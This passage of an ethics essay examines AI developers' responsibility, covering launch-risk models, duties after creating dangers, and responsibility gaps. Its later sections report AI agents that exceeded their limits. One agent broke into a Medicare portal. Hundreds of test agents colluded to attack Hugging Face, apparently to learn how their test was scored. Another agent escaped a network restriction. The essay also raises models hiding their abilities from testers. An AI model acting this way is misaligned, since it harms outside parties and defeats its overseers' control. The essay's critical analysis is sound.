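Both people face the same launch, so the risk can't be set separately for each. At a risk of 50%, the first person's life expectancy rises from 5 years to 12.5, while the second person's falls from 60 years to 40. The young would bear a danger for the benefit of the old, much as the plant's neighbours did for the rest of the town. If success would give everyone 1,400 years, the two limits would be 99.6% and 95.7%, and this conflict would almost disappear. It is therefore reasonable to treat humanity as a single patient only if success would extend people's lives enormously.

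Bostrom accepts that interests conflict, and he thinks that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Giving priority to the worst off would therefore favor launching sooner. He considers the opposing view that a life is like a cup that is full after about seventy years, so extra years matter little to the old. He cites a study against this view, in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most a month of a remaining year to have excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their remaining time.

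Giving priority to the worst off does not clearly favour haste. Bostrom identifies the worst off by how people would fare without the launch. If one judges instead by how lives actually turn out, the worst off would include children killed by a failed launch, who would have lived far fewer years than someone who died at 85 waiting for a cure.

A more obvious weakness of the analogy is that a heart patient consents to his own operation, whereas a developer would decide for eight billion other people. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks a developer should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population.

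Häggström also doubts that most people want what Bostrom's model maximises. If they were asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, he expects that they would dismiss the question as absurd rather than name a percentage. He rejects as paternalistic the idea of launching anyway on the grounds that they misunderstand their own interests. He offers no survey to support his guess, but people plainly care about things that a count of life-years leaves out, such as whether their children will be happy or whether they will understand the world they live in.

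When readers raised similar criticism, Bostrom replied that a patient who makes the final decision can still benefit from someone working out the odds, and that one can likewise study how AI would affect people's interests without settling who should decide. He also argues in the paper that grandparents may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake, while younger people may want to hurry for their parents' sake, so these concerns may roughly cancel out.

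That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but better odds are not enough to make launching permissible. Bostrom himself says that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". A developer that cited his figures to justify launching would be claiming much more than he does.

### Leaving out future people

All of Bostrom's models count only the interests of people alive today, so extinction is bad in them only because it would kill those people. He leaves the wider question of future generations for later work. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he had argued that if future people count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it makes extinction less likely.

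The restriction greatly changes the timing results. Suppose someone cares only about whether humanity survives, and thinks that other dangers carry a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction. If that figure replaces the individual's 2.5% risk of death in the equation, and AI risk falls by a tenth each year, they should stop waiting when AI risk reaches just under 1%, rather than 19%.

Even a modest concern for later generations would justify a longer wait. In the earlier case, where the risk starts at 50%, the optimal wait in the model is 9.4 years. If people alive today were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for those who come after them, they could wait almost 20 years, and the risk at launch would then be about 6%.

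Some readers pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom says that p could also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. On that reading, in the simple model, a 97% chance of killing everyone is no worse than killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second option monstrous, but it would leave survivors who could have children. Anyone who cares at all about future generations therefore has a reason to think the gamble is even worse.

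Bostrom replied that killing a randomly chosen part of the population might differ morally from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the numbers were the same. He may be right, but his reply relies on the difference between doing and allowing harm, which his models leave out. It is also more useful to a government deciding whether to stop AI development than to a developer, because a company that launches the system does more than allow progress to continue.

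He defends the restriction by arguing that concern for existing people may be one part of a more complex moral view, and that philosophers often work out the implications of one part at a time. He also thinks that governments behave more as if they cared only about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. This is probably true, but most people hold neither view. Someone can care more about her neighbours than about people in the year 3000 and still think it would be terrible if nobody were alive then.

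Häggström is less forgiving, though he counts Bostrom among the thinkers who have most influenced his views on AI. He thinks Bostrom must take responsibility for publishing this half of the analysis first, because policymakers might act on it before he publishes the other half. He especially worries that it will encourage Amodei to press on. This criticism concerns Bostrom's priorities and doesn't show that his calculation is mistaken.

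### Whether delaying AI kills people

A company that simply decides to wait before developing AI at most allows the deaths of people AI would have saved, as it would by leaving the town's disease alone. Some supporters of rapid development say that anyone who delays AI is harming or even killing these people. Bostrom more carefully counts their deaths against waiting. The company may still need a good reason to wait, and a consequentialist will think it needs as good a reason as it would need to kill them.

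The claim has more force against a government that forbids others to build AI. If a gunman stops a surgeon from operating and the patient dies, we would naturally say the gunman killed the patient. A ban on AI also blocks help that someone else was ready to give. Under McMahan's test for removing barriers, the ban might even count as doing harm, because the government did not provide the help it blocks.

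But the surgeon endangers only a patient who has agreed to the operation. Suppose he could treat his patient only by making a gas that might kill everyone in the hospital. A guard who stopped him would be protecting the other people in the building, and few would call the guard a killer if the patient died. A government that bans a dangerous AI system is more like the guard. This defence would not cover a badly drafted ban that also stopped harmless medical software.

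Even if one counts the deaths during a delay as killings, one must compare them with the deaths that the delay prevents. At 170,000 deaths a day, a year's delay loses at most about 62 million lives. Lowering the risk of universal death by one percentage point saves 80 million lives in expectation, counting only people now alive. A year's delay therefore saves more lives than it loses if it reduces the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points. If the risk is 50% and falls by a tenth, to 45%, in the first year, the delay saves 400 million lives in expectation.

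If the delay doesn't reduce the risk, however, it benefits no one, including those who die during it. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could fail. Work might move to secret programmes or less careful countries, computing power might accumulate and cause a more dangerous leap when the pause ended, or a temporary pause might become permanent. These are good reasons to ask what a particular delay would achieve, but they don't show that every delay would fail.

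The number of deaths also depends on what else medicine can do. Bostrom says that if the rate of age-related decline were about to fall by 90% within five years without superintelligence, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching. He does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, although its likelihood could affect the best launch date more than most of the numbers he varies. A narrower AI system built for medical research might provide some of the same cures with much less danger. In the town example, this would be like finding a way to make the drug without a lethal stage.

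### The comparison with pathogen research

Biologists have argued about a similar choice for more than a decade. Some researchers make viruses more dangerous in the laboratory, hoping to learn how to prevent natural pandemics. The existing hazard is that a pandemic will arise naturally, and the new risk is that an altered virus will escape and start one.

In 2014, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the public health expert Thomas Inglesby estimated that risk in the journal *mBio*. They used records of accidental infections in American high-security laboratories and an estimate of how likely an infected worker would be to spread a new strain of influenza widely. They concluded that each year of such work in one laboratory carried a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic. They multiplied this chance by the possible death toll to get between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year.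 Even the lower figure is 200 times the yearly toll expected from the plant.

The virologist Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory in Rotterdam had done some of this research, replied in the same journal in 2015. He argued that accident records from other laboratories are a poor guide to the risk in a laboratory with much stronger precautions. He estimated that the kind of accident Lipsitch and Inglesby feared would happen in his laboratory less than once in 33 billion years.

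Fouchier was right that precautions matter and that an average can mislead. But a probability as small as his doesn't deserve much trust, because the chance that his calculation overlooks something, such as a worker who breaks the rules, is far greater than the probability he calculated. Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is more believable, partly because it is so wide. AI developers are in a worse position than either side, because they have no records of past catastrophes on which to base an estimate.

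Neither estimate is enough to decide whether the research is worth doing, because that also depends on how many deaths the research prevents. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure, each laboratory-year would have to prevent at least 2,000 deaths in expectation, or 20,000 with a harm weight of 10. Knowledge of how viruses change could conceivably save that many people, but it is very hard to show that a particular experiment will.

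American policy has changed several times. In October 2014, the government paused funding for certain "gain-of-function" experiments, which were expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It ended the pause in December 2017 and began to review such proposals individually. Reviewers had to find that the potential benefits justified the risks, and that no safer, feasible method could answer the same question equally well. In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China and other countries of concern, and to suspend it in the United States until a new policy was ready.

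The reviewers' question about safer methods would be worth asking AI developers. Bostrom derives his 97% limit by comparing launching a superintelligence only with never launching one, so the limit cannot rule out a safer way to achieve most of the same benefits. But the American rules on viruses have worked mainly through public funding, which gives the government little leverage over AI companies funded by investors.

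## What people owe after creating a danger

Once the company has started its reactor, the plant is an existing hazard, like the disease. Suppose a walker and the company's director both notice a cracked valve, and either could prevent an explosion by ringing the control room. Both should ring, but the director seems to have the stronger duty, because if the valve fails, her company will have killed the neighbours, while the walker will only have let them die.

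### The poisoned teapot

The standard example is Poisoner, a case discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In the morning, a woman puts a lethal dose of poison into a teapot that one man drinks from at the same time every afternoon. At midday she can still warn him. If she keeps quiet, she fails to stop her earlier act from becoming a killing, which philosophers call letting oneself do harm. She does not kill him at midday, because he dies from what she did in the morning.

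Jason Hanna's *Doing, Allowing, and the Moral Relevance of the Past* (2015) uses two cases to assess how bad her silence is. In the first, she can either warn the man or save five strangers from drowning. Anyone else choosing between one rescue and five should save the five, but it seems that she must warn the man. Her silence is therefore worse than allowing a death. In the second, five people are about to drink the tea, and she can reach them only by driving over an innocent person who lies unconscious on a narrow mountain path. If keeping quiet were as bad as killing, she would be choosing between killing one and killing five, and she should drive on. But it seems that she may not, so her silence is less bad than doing harm.

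The verdict about the drowning strangers may depend partly on her being a murderer. Suppose a pharmacist has given a customer the wrong pills because the manufacturer mislabelled the box. She must certainly ring him. But if ringing him meant leaving five people to drown, it is much less obvious that she should. So perhaps only people who were at fault in creating a danger must put its victims ahead of a larger number of strangers. An AI developer is usually somewhere between the murderer and the pharmacist, since it means no harm but knows it is taking a risk.

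Ingmar Persson doubts that any principle can explain this middle status. One candidate is that what a person does now matters most. That explains why the poisoner may not drive over the person on the path, but not why she must warn the man, since she would kill nobody now by saving the swimmers instead. The other candidate is that a person's own agency matters more than anything outside it. That explains the warning, but it seems to imply that she should drive on, because she would then have killed one person rather than five. Persson also finds neither idea convincing in itself. He asks why the present moment should matter so much, and he thinks special concern for one's own violations of rights has "an air of repulsive moral self-indulgence". He also imagines someone whose finger is about to twitch on a trigger, and denies that it can matter morally whether a twitch comes from inside or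 outside the body.

A defender of the constraint against doing harm can reply by appealing to the claims of the people affected rather than to the poisoner's record. The tea drinker has a right that she not kill him, which she can still respect by warning him, while the swimmers have at most a claim to her help. The person on the path also has a right not to be killed, and he can say that her crimes are no reason to kill him. Both verdicts then follow from what she owes to particular people, and neither requires her to care about her own record. Persson could object that the five tea drinkers have the same right as the person on the path, but this is the familiar objection to any constraint against killing.

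*Letting Climate Change* argues that contrived-looking cases like Poisoner have the same structure as climate change. A country that has emitted carbon dioxide for decades helped to start the process that leads to future floods, and it now fails to reduce the damage. Unruh classifies the present failure as allowing harm, and argues separately that one's own agency matters, which would explain why such a country owes more than one that never had any industry. This argument is easiest to accept when the people who emitted are the same people who can now act. Many of those who ran power stations in 1950 are dead, and their grandchildren are more like the later owner of the plant, who inherits a danger she did not start.

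### What the law requires

English and American law does not generally require people to rescue strangers, but a person who has created a danger may commit a crime by ignoring it. In *Regina v Miller*, a homeless man fell asleep in an empty house with a lighted cigarette and woke to find his mattress on fire. He told the police that he had nothing to put the fire out with, so he went to sleep in the next room. ICLR's *Regina Respondent and Miller Appellant* (1983) records that the House of Lords held that an accident followed by a deliberate omission could amount to arson. Lord Diplock saw no reason to exempt someone who fails to do what he can "to counteract a danger that one has oneself created", provided he has the state of mind that the crime requires.

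The Court of Appeal treated everything from the dropped cigarette to the walk into the next room as one continuous act. On that view, Miller simply burned the house. Lord Diplock preferred to say that Miller acquired a responsibility when he woke and saw what he had done. The conviction stood on either view, but Lord Diplock's is closer to Hanna's because it separates the original act from the later failure to act. He also remarked that English law would not have punished the priest and the Levite who walked past the wounded man in the parable of the Good Samaritan.

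American civil law has a similar rule in the *Restatement (3d.) (Liability for Physical and Emotional Harm) § 39*, a summary of the law by judges, lawyers and scholars at the American Law Institute. Under section 39, someone whose earlier conduct creates a continuing risk of physical harm must take reasonable care to prevent or minimise that harm, even if the conduct broke no legal duty. The harm must be of a type characteristic of the conduct. Courts do not have to follow the Restatement, and one rejected its whole approach to duty in a case about asbestos fibres that workers had carried home on their clothes.

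Neither rule depends on earlier fault, and this seems right morally too. If the company built its plant with everyone's agreement and the best engineering available, it would still have to do something about the cracked valve.

### What follows from having created a danger

The poisoner's duties all come from the aim of stopping what she did in the morning from killing anyone. She may have to monitor the house to see whether anyone is about to drink, and she has to warn the man about the poison. If he doesn't believe her, she has to contain the danger by locking the kitchen. If she can reach the teapot, she should withdraw the danger by pouring the tea away. Withdrawal is best because it also protects a guest who arrives early, which a warning to the man does not.

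If he drinks the tea and survives, she must compensate him. This duty applies only when prevention has failed, and it can't replace her other duties, because she can't compensate him if he dies.

For an AI developer, how many of these duties it can carry out depends on how it released the model:

| Duty | Hosted release | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | It can examine requests and answers | It can test its own copy and read public reports, but cannot see what users do |
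| Warn | It can contact users and any victims it can identify | It can warn the public, but rarely knows who has copies or whom they threaten |
| Contain | It can add filters and suspend accounts | It can offer a safer version, which users may ignore |
| Withdraw | It can switch the model off | It cannot recall the copies |
| Compensate | It can pay, and its records help to trace the harm | It can pay, but victims may be unable to show which model was involved |

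Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot withdraw the model and can do little to monitor or contain it. It can still warn people and compensate them for harm, but less effectively. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can do all five, but only if it looks at what the model is doing and tells people what it finds.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI did not do this quickly enough in Australia. In June 2026 it asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one government institute and then, early on 19 June Australian time, broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, the public health insurer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from emails and messages that the government released in November:

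- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs.
- On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public.
- On 11 September, almost 36 hours later, the agency's staff noticed the email.
- On 15 September, they confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline.
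- On 19 September, the prime minister's office learned of the breach.

Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. The deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

But for at least 29 days, OpenAI knew that the portal had a security hole and did not tell the people who ran it, although anyone else who found the hole could have used it. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that the company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". That would be a good reason to delay a full account of what had happened, since a false alarm wastes the recipient's time, but it is a poor reason to delay a private message saying that the portal might be insecure. Jason Kwon,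 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, acknowledged at a parliamentary hearing in October that the response "was not good enough" and that it is better to inform people even with partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

The security hole was an existing hazard in an old system, not one OpenAI had created, and a stranger who found it by chance should also have told the agency. OpenAI owed more than a stranger would, because its agent had used the hole to read internal files and leave a test file on the server. Only OpenAI had the full record of what the agent had done, so the agency needed OpenAI's help to check the damage. The email offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

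In the company's favour, it searched for such incidents and reported this one itself, and Kwon agreed that the agency might not otherwise have discovered it. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, and says it spends over $500,000 a day on the search. This is a serious monitoring effort, but it came after the harm. OpenAI was also slow to decide how to warn people. According to MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026), it did not promise a framework for reporting attacks by escaped agents until early September, after criticism over an incident in the spring that it had not reported.

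### A user who might kill

A developer's obligations are harder to determine when the danger comes from a user. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June, after its systems and staff flagged her conversations about gun violence, but it had not told the police. The company said it had considered telling them but found no credible risk of serious physical harm, according to CBS News' *OpenAI sued by families of school shooting victims in Canada's Tumbler Ridge*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

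Survivors, victims' families, the local school district and the province are suing OpenAI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports their allegation that company leaders vetoed a safety team's recommendation to go to the police. OpenAI disputes parts of this account, including who was involved in the decision.

In November, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss all 41 suits, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). It pointed out that none of the user's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. It also argued that it had no duty to warn the police, and that California's requirement that psychotherapists protect others does not apply to it. Therapists have that duty because of their relationship with the patient, whether or not they made the patient dangerous. OpenAI's argument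 may therefore defeat a duty based on a relationship, but it does not rebut the claim that ChatGPT helped create the danger.

The difference mattered in an American case in which a tenant sued after a sexual assault at her apartment complex. CALI's *Duty As a Function of Foreseeability (Socratic Script)* reproduces part of the judgment. The court had to reconcile everyone's duty to take reasonable care not to expose others to an unreasonable risk of harm with the principle that private persons have no general duty to protect others from criminals. It concluded that landlords have no general duty to prevent attacks, but may have one if they are responsible for a known defect in the building that foreseeably makes an attack more likely.

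By the same reasoning, if ChatGPT merely received the young woman's thoughts, OpenAI was like a bystander who overhears a threat. If the chatbot encouraged her or helped her plan, the company was closer to the poisoner, though the killer's free choice came between OpenAI and the deaths. The plaintiffs claim that the chatbot did help her. Few of the conversations were public when they sued, but on 3 December a federal judge ruled that most must go on the public record, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). Her ruling did not decide whether OpenAI had a duty to warn.

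Even a bystander should usually report a credible threat to kill, because a phone call takes so little effort. But a company with hundreds of millions of users receives a lot of violent messages, many of them from novelists, gamers and people who are just angry. If one in every 1,000 users flagged by its filters would go on to attack someone, reporting them all would send the police to 999 harmless people for each attacker. Users in distress might also stop confiding in anyone. It is therefore reasonable to set some threshold for reporting. The Medicare case did not raise this problem, because warning the agency did not expose any user or accuse anyone.

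Banning the account was also a weaker measure than it looks. A ban ends the company's own contribution to the danger, but the user can still act, and if the ban works, the company can no longer see what she is planning. A developer that withdraws its service because of such a danger therefore has more reason to warn somebody. In this case, the ban did not keep her off the service, because she opened a second account.

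Compensation is also in dispute. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, accused OpenAI of walking away from mediation and called this inexcusable and disgraceful, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The company may owe the families only an apology for its silence if it was a bystander, but it owes them more than an apology if its product contributed to the killings.

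### Risks that nobody can take back

Lord Diplock's rule covers only measures within a person's power. It should not excuse a poisoner who smashed the only telephone before she poisoned the tea, even though she could do nothing to help by midday, because smashing the telephone was part of what she did wrong. A developer that publishes its model's weights is likewise responsible for giving up control, as is a driver who jams the accelerator and jumps out.

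A developer that publishes a model's weights may need stronger grounds than one that hosts the same model. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of containing a hidden flaw that would let criminals kill 5 people a month, and the flaw would be discovered after two months. A developer hosting the model could then switch it off, so the flaw would kill 10 people and the expected toll is 1 death. If the developer has published the weights, the deaths would continue until society adapted. If that took five years, the flaw would kill 300 people and the expected toll is 30 deaths. For a consequentialist, an expected benefit of ten lives saved would justify hosting the model but not publishing it.

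The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave a general version of this argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They showed that a reversible choice has extra value when better information is coming, even for someone who does not mind risk. A developer that can still reverse its decision can act on what it learns.

Someone who cannot undo a risk needs stronger grounds for creating it, mainly because she cannot correct her own mistakes about how large it is. Suppose two campers light fires in a dry wood. One lights a large fire and has a bucket of water beside her, while the other lights a small fire and has no water. If we know that each fire has the same chance of burning down a nearby farm, once we allow for the water, I see little reason to ask the second camper for a better excuse than the first. But if the campers are only guessing at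 the chances, the water also protects the farm against a bad guess. AI developers are mostly guessing, so they need stronger grounds for a release they cannot undo, even if its expected harm appears equal to that of a release they can.

Defenders of open weights can answer that irreversibility protects benefits too. A company that goes bankrupt, raises its prices or gives in to a censor cannot take a published model away from the hospital that relies on it. They can add that a hosted release is not fully reversible either, because switching off a model does not undo break-ins its agents have already carried out or make users forget what they learned from it. These replies are fair, and may well be enough if the model could do only modest damage. They are much weaker if the model could kill thousands, because those deaths would be permanent and the hospital could probably find another model.

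A developer can also reduce the problem by hosting a model first and publishing its weights later. If a trial period would reveal the hidden flaw 80% of the time, the expected toll after publication falls from 30 to 6, though the trial itself adds about 1. The delay hurts people who need the weights now. Users also cannot retrain a hosted model to stop refusing requests, so the developer would have to test the effects of such retraining itself before publishing the weights.

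## What AI developers answer for when they build and release models

Even after months of testing, a model may cause harm that nobody expected. Its developer can then say that it did not choose the harm and could not have foreseen it. If that is a good defence, and if a machine cannot be to blame either, then nobody is to blame. Philosophers call this the responsibility gap.

### Control and knowledge

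As Goetze explains in *Mind the Gap* (2022), philosophers widely accept that a person who causes a harm is morally responsible for it only if two further conditions are met. She must have had some control over whether the harm happened, and she either knew or should have known that it could result from what she did.

Both conditions are harder to apply to an AI developer than to the company with the plant. Engineers design every valve in a reactor, but a learning process sets the billions of parameters in an AI model, using training data and rewards that the developer chooses. Users then put the model into situations that the developer never tested.

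Philosophers also disagree about when someone "should have known". Michael Zimmerman holds that people are to blame for their ignorance only if it results from something they did while knowing it was wrong. George Sher holds that they can also be to blame if it comes from their own traits, such as carelessness. Suppose a developer records everything its agents do, but nobody has read the records, which contain evidence of a break-in. On Zimmerman's view, the developer is to blame for missing it only if somebody knew that leaving the records unread was wrong. On Sher's view, if it extends to companies, the developer is to blame if it missed the break-in through carelessness. Sher's view seems better here, because on Zimmerman's a company could avoid blame by making sure nobody asked whether the records should be read.

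### The gap and the replies to it

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) begins with how people usually assign responsibility for machines. The manufacturer's manual describes what the machine will do. Anyone who operates the machine as the manual says accepts responsibility for the results, and the manufacturer answers for it if the machine behaves differently. A machine that keeps learning upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, who then misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed. A machine that learns by trial and error will make some errors, and Matthias thinks it unjust to blame people for errors they could neither predict nor prevent.

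In *Killer robots*, Sparrow (2007) considers an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He argues that the programmers are not responsible, both because they may have warned the army that the weapon could choose the wrong targets and because they can no more answer for a truly autonomous machine than parents can for children who have left home. The commanding officer is not responsible either, because he did not control the machine's choice, and the machine cannot be held responsible because nobody knows how to punish it. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical, because someone must be able to answer for every death in a war.

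Matthias thinks society cannot realistically give up learning machines and must find new ways to deal with the responsibility gap, whereas Sparrow treats the gap as a reason not to use the weapon. Sparrow's conclusion is more awkward for an AI developer. If nobody could answer for the harm a model might do, the developer has a reason not to release it and can hardly use the same fact as an excuse afterwards. His comparison with parents is less convincing, because developers choose all of a model's training data, test many copies of it and sell access to it, and parents do none of this with a child.

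Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, replies that the commander does control something, though it is more general than the bombing. On his definition, she controls an outcome if she could give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if she gave it and would not occur otherwise. She may not control whether the drone bombs these particular soldiers, but she controls whether people in the area face a risk of wrongful attack, because she decides whether to send the drone. Himmelreich argues that this is enough control to help ground her responsibility.

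A developer has the same kind of control whenever it can decide not to train or release a model. The definition is harder to satisfy if a rival is about to release something equally dangerous, because much the same risk would then exist either way. But Himmelreich presents the definition only as a sufficient condition, so a developer that doesn't meet it may still have control.

Goetze grants that perhaps nobody is to blame but argues that developers must take responsibility anyway. If a child angrily pours hot gravy over a cousin at dinner, her parents should apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help to clean up. If they only scolded her, as a bystander might, they would have misunderstood part of what being a parent involves. Goetze calls their position moral entanglement, because it is unclear where their agency ends and the child's begins. AI developers are entangled with their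 systems in a similar way, since they set up the training and judge when it is finished. They should therefore apologise, explain what happened, help the victims and correct the system.

Goetze's account fits honest accidents well. But it holds that entanglement is stronger when the connection matters more to a person's identity, which oddly implies that an engineer whose work is central to her identity owes the victims more than a colleague who is only there for the salary. The account is also too lenient toward a developer that knew it was taking a serious risk.

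Some recent writers accept that there is a responsibility gap but see little wrong with it. Huzeyfe Demirtas (2025), in *AI responsibility gap*, argues that older technologies produced such gaps too and that they are no reason to avoid AI. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* also denies that a gap must be a problem. They may be right about a lift that works badly, but Sparrow points out that grieving relatives are entitled to know why someone died and who is responsible, and "nobody" is a poor answer if the makers had predicted deaths of that kind.

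### Foreseeing a kind of harm

Matthias considered the reply that makers can predict errors statistically. He wrote that even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, errors are still possible, so the statistic does not help settle who is responsible. This seems mistaken, because an officer who fires long-range artillery knows that some shells will land in the wrong place, and as Sparrow notes, we hold the officer responsible for the people those shells kill.

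English and Scottish courts have had to decide how precisely a person must be able to foresee a harm to be liable for it. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left paraffin lamps around an open manhole. Two boys were playing there when a lamp fell in, and the vapour exploded and badly burned one of them. The House of Lords held that he could recover damages because anyone could have expected a child to burn himself on the lamps, even though nobody could have expected the explosion. In *Doughty v Turner* (1964), a cover slipped into a vat of molten chemicals, which erupted shortly afterwards and burned a worker. The Court of Appeal decided for his employer, which could have foreseen a splash but not an eruption.

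These decisions are hard to reconcile because almost any accident is foreseeable under one description and surprising under another. A sensible way to choose the description is to ask what precaution the foreseeable danger called for. Guarding the lamps would have protected the boy from both an ordinary burn and the explosion, so *Hughes* looks right. *Doughty* looks doubtful, because keeping the cover out of the vat would have prevented both a splash and an eruption. By this test, a developer that can foresee its agents breaking into outside computers must isolate them properly, even if it cannot predict which computers they might attack or why.

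Developers' own reports show that they have foreseen harms of this kind. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 concluded that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, but added that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks". Häggström compares this report with the physicists' report before the first nuclear test, because in both cases the people in charge went ahead. In February 2026, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, the safety report published with the model, treated the model's hacking ability as "High" as a precaution. In June, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 said that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", though Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

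Tests can also show how often to expect a harm. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in simulation, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task, The Next Web reported in September 2026. A developer with that figure can't claim that such attacks are unforeseeable, even though nobody could have predicted which runs would go wrong.

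A warning shows foresight only if it is specific enough to act on, which a general statement that AI may cause harm is not. Blaming developers only for dangers they knew about could also punish honesty, because a developer that tests its models thoroughly will know about more dangers than one that never looks. The "should have known" standard avoids this by also blaming the second developer for not looking. Häggström adds that no finite number of tests can cover every situation a model will meet, and that a clever model might hide its abilities from the testers. A developer that accepts this must leave a safety margin for the dangers its tests will miss.

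### From training to release

A developer's connection to a possible harm changes as the model moves from training towards the public.

| Stage | Does it do, enable or allow harm? | What could it foresee? | What can it undo? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Does harm if the model affects outsiders during training; otherwise it has only created a hazard | That dangerous abilities may appear, but not exactly which or when | It can stop the run and delete the model |
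| Internal testing | Does harm if its agents attack outsiders | That agents tested on dangerous tasks may go beyond them | It can end the test, but not reverse an intrusion |
| Hosted release | Enables users' crimes; arguably does harm when an agent acts unasked | The main kinds of misuse and, from its records, rough rates | It can withdraw access, but not reverse past harm |
| Open-weight release | Enables harm | The same kinds, and that some users will remove the safeguards | Almost nothing |
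| Withholding | Allows any harm that the model would have prevented | The lost benefits, roughly | It can release the model later, but not help those who needed it sooner |

The second row became a practical matter in July 2026, when agents in one of OpenAI's hacking tests broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been finding out how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out.

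The harm to Hugging Face came from a test inside OpenAI, so it involved no release and no user. That leaves the question of whether OpenAI or its agents did the harm. Woollard describes a view on which autonomous machines are closer to earthquakes than to people, because they lack the conscious states that real action requires. If so, no other agent came between OpenAI and Hugging Face, and OpenAI is like someone who opens a floodgate. She also discusses a view on which machines could one day be morally responsible themselves. Even then, OpenAI would have to answer for what its agents did, just as a company that sends staff to practise burglary must answer for the houses they enter. Woollard thinks people may have to settle such questions by convention. A good convention would be that a developer counts as doing whatever its agents do while it alone is running them.

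OpenAI could have foreseen this kind of harm. METR had argued in January 2025 that AI models can be dangerous before public deployment. Häggström repeated the point that August, noting that testing a model means first deploying it to the testers, whom it might manipulate. OpenAI had also rated an earlier model's hacking ability as High. Its agent had broken into the Australian Medicare portal three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, though the company may not yet have known. If it didn't, its situation is close to the case of the unread records.

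In OpenAI's defence, it had tried to isolate the agents, and a developer that stopped testing would release models without knowing how they might behave. Its failure was also not unique, since Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. But Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, and the value of testing does not justify exposing outsiders to danger when better isolation would avoid it. A developer also has less excuse for being surprised after each incident. On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot, as Press Trust of India reported. That incident was much less serious, but the company had already seen its agents escape their limits by then.

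After release, the user's choice often separates the developer from the harm, but not always. If a criminal asks a hosted agent to rob an airline's customers, the developer at most enables the theft. If an ordinary customer asks the same agent to find a cheap flight and it breaks into the airline's systems without being asked, nobody else chose the break-in, so the developer is closer to having done it.

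OpenAI chose the option in the last row of the table for GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. According to a Reuters report in September, the company shelved the model because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. If OpenAI had released the model after those tests, it could not have used ignorance of the danger as an excuse. By withholding it, OpenAI at most allowed harms that the model might have prevented, and customers could still use its predecessor.

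But a developer may still use a model that it withholds from the public. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal were running inside OpenAI at the time. If OpenAI runs GPT-6.1 Astra internally, the public is safe from it only as long as the company can confine it.

### Many hands

AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic are made up of thousands of people. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which it is hard to find anyone responsible for a decision because many officials contributed to it. Goetze notes that AI development makes this problem worse because teams make most of the decisions and the people who build a system are far from the harm.

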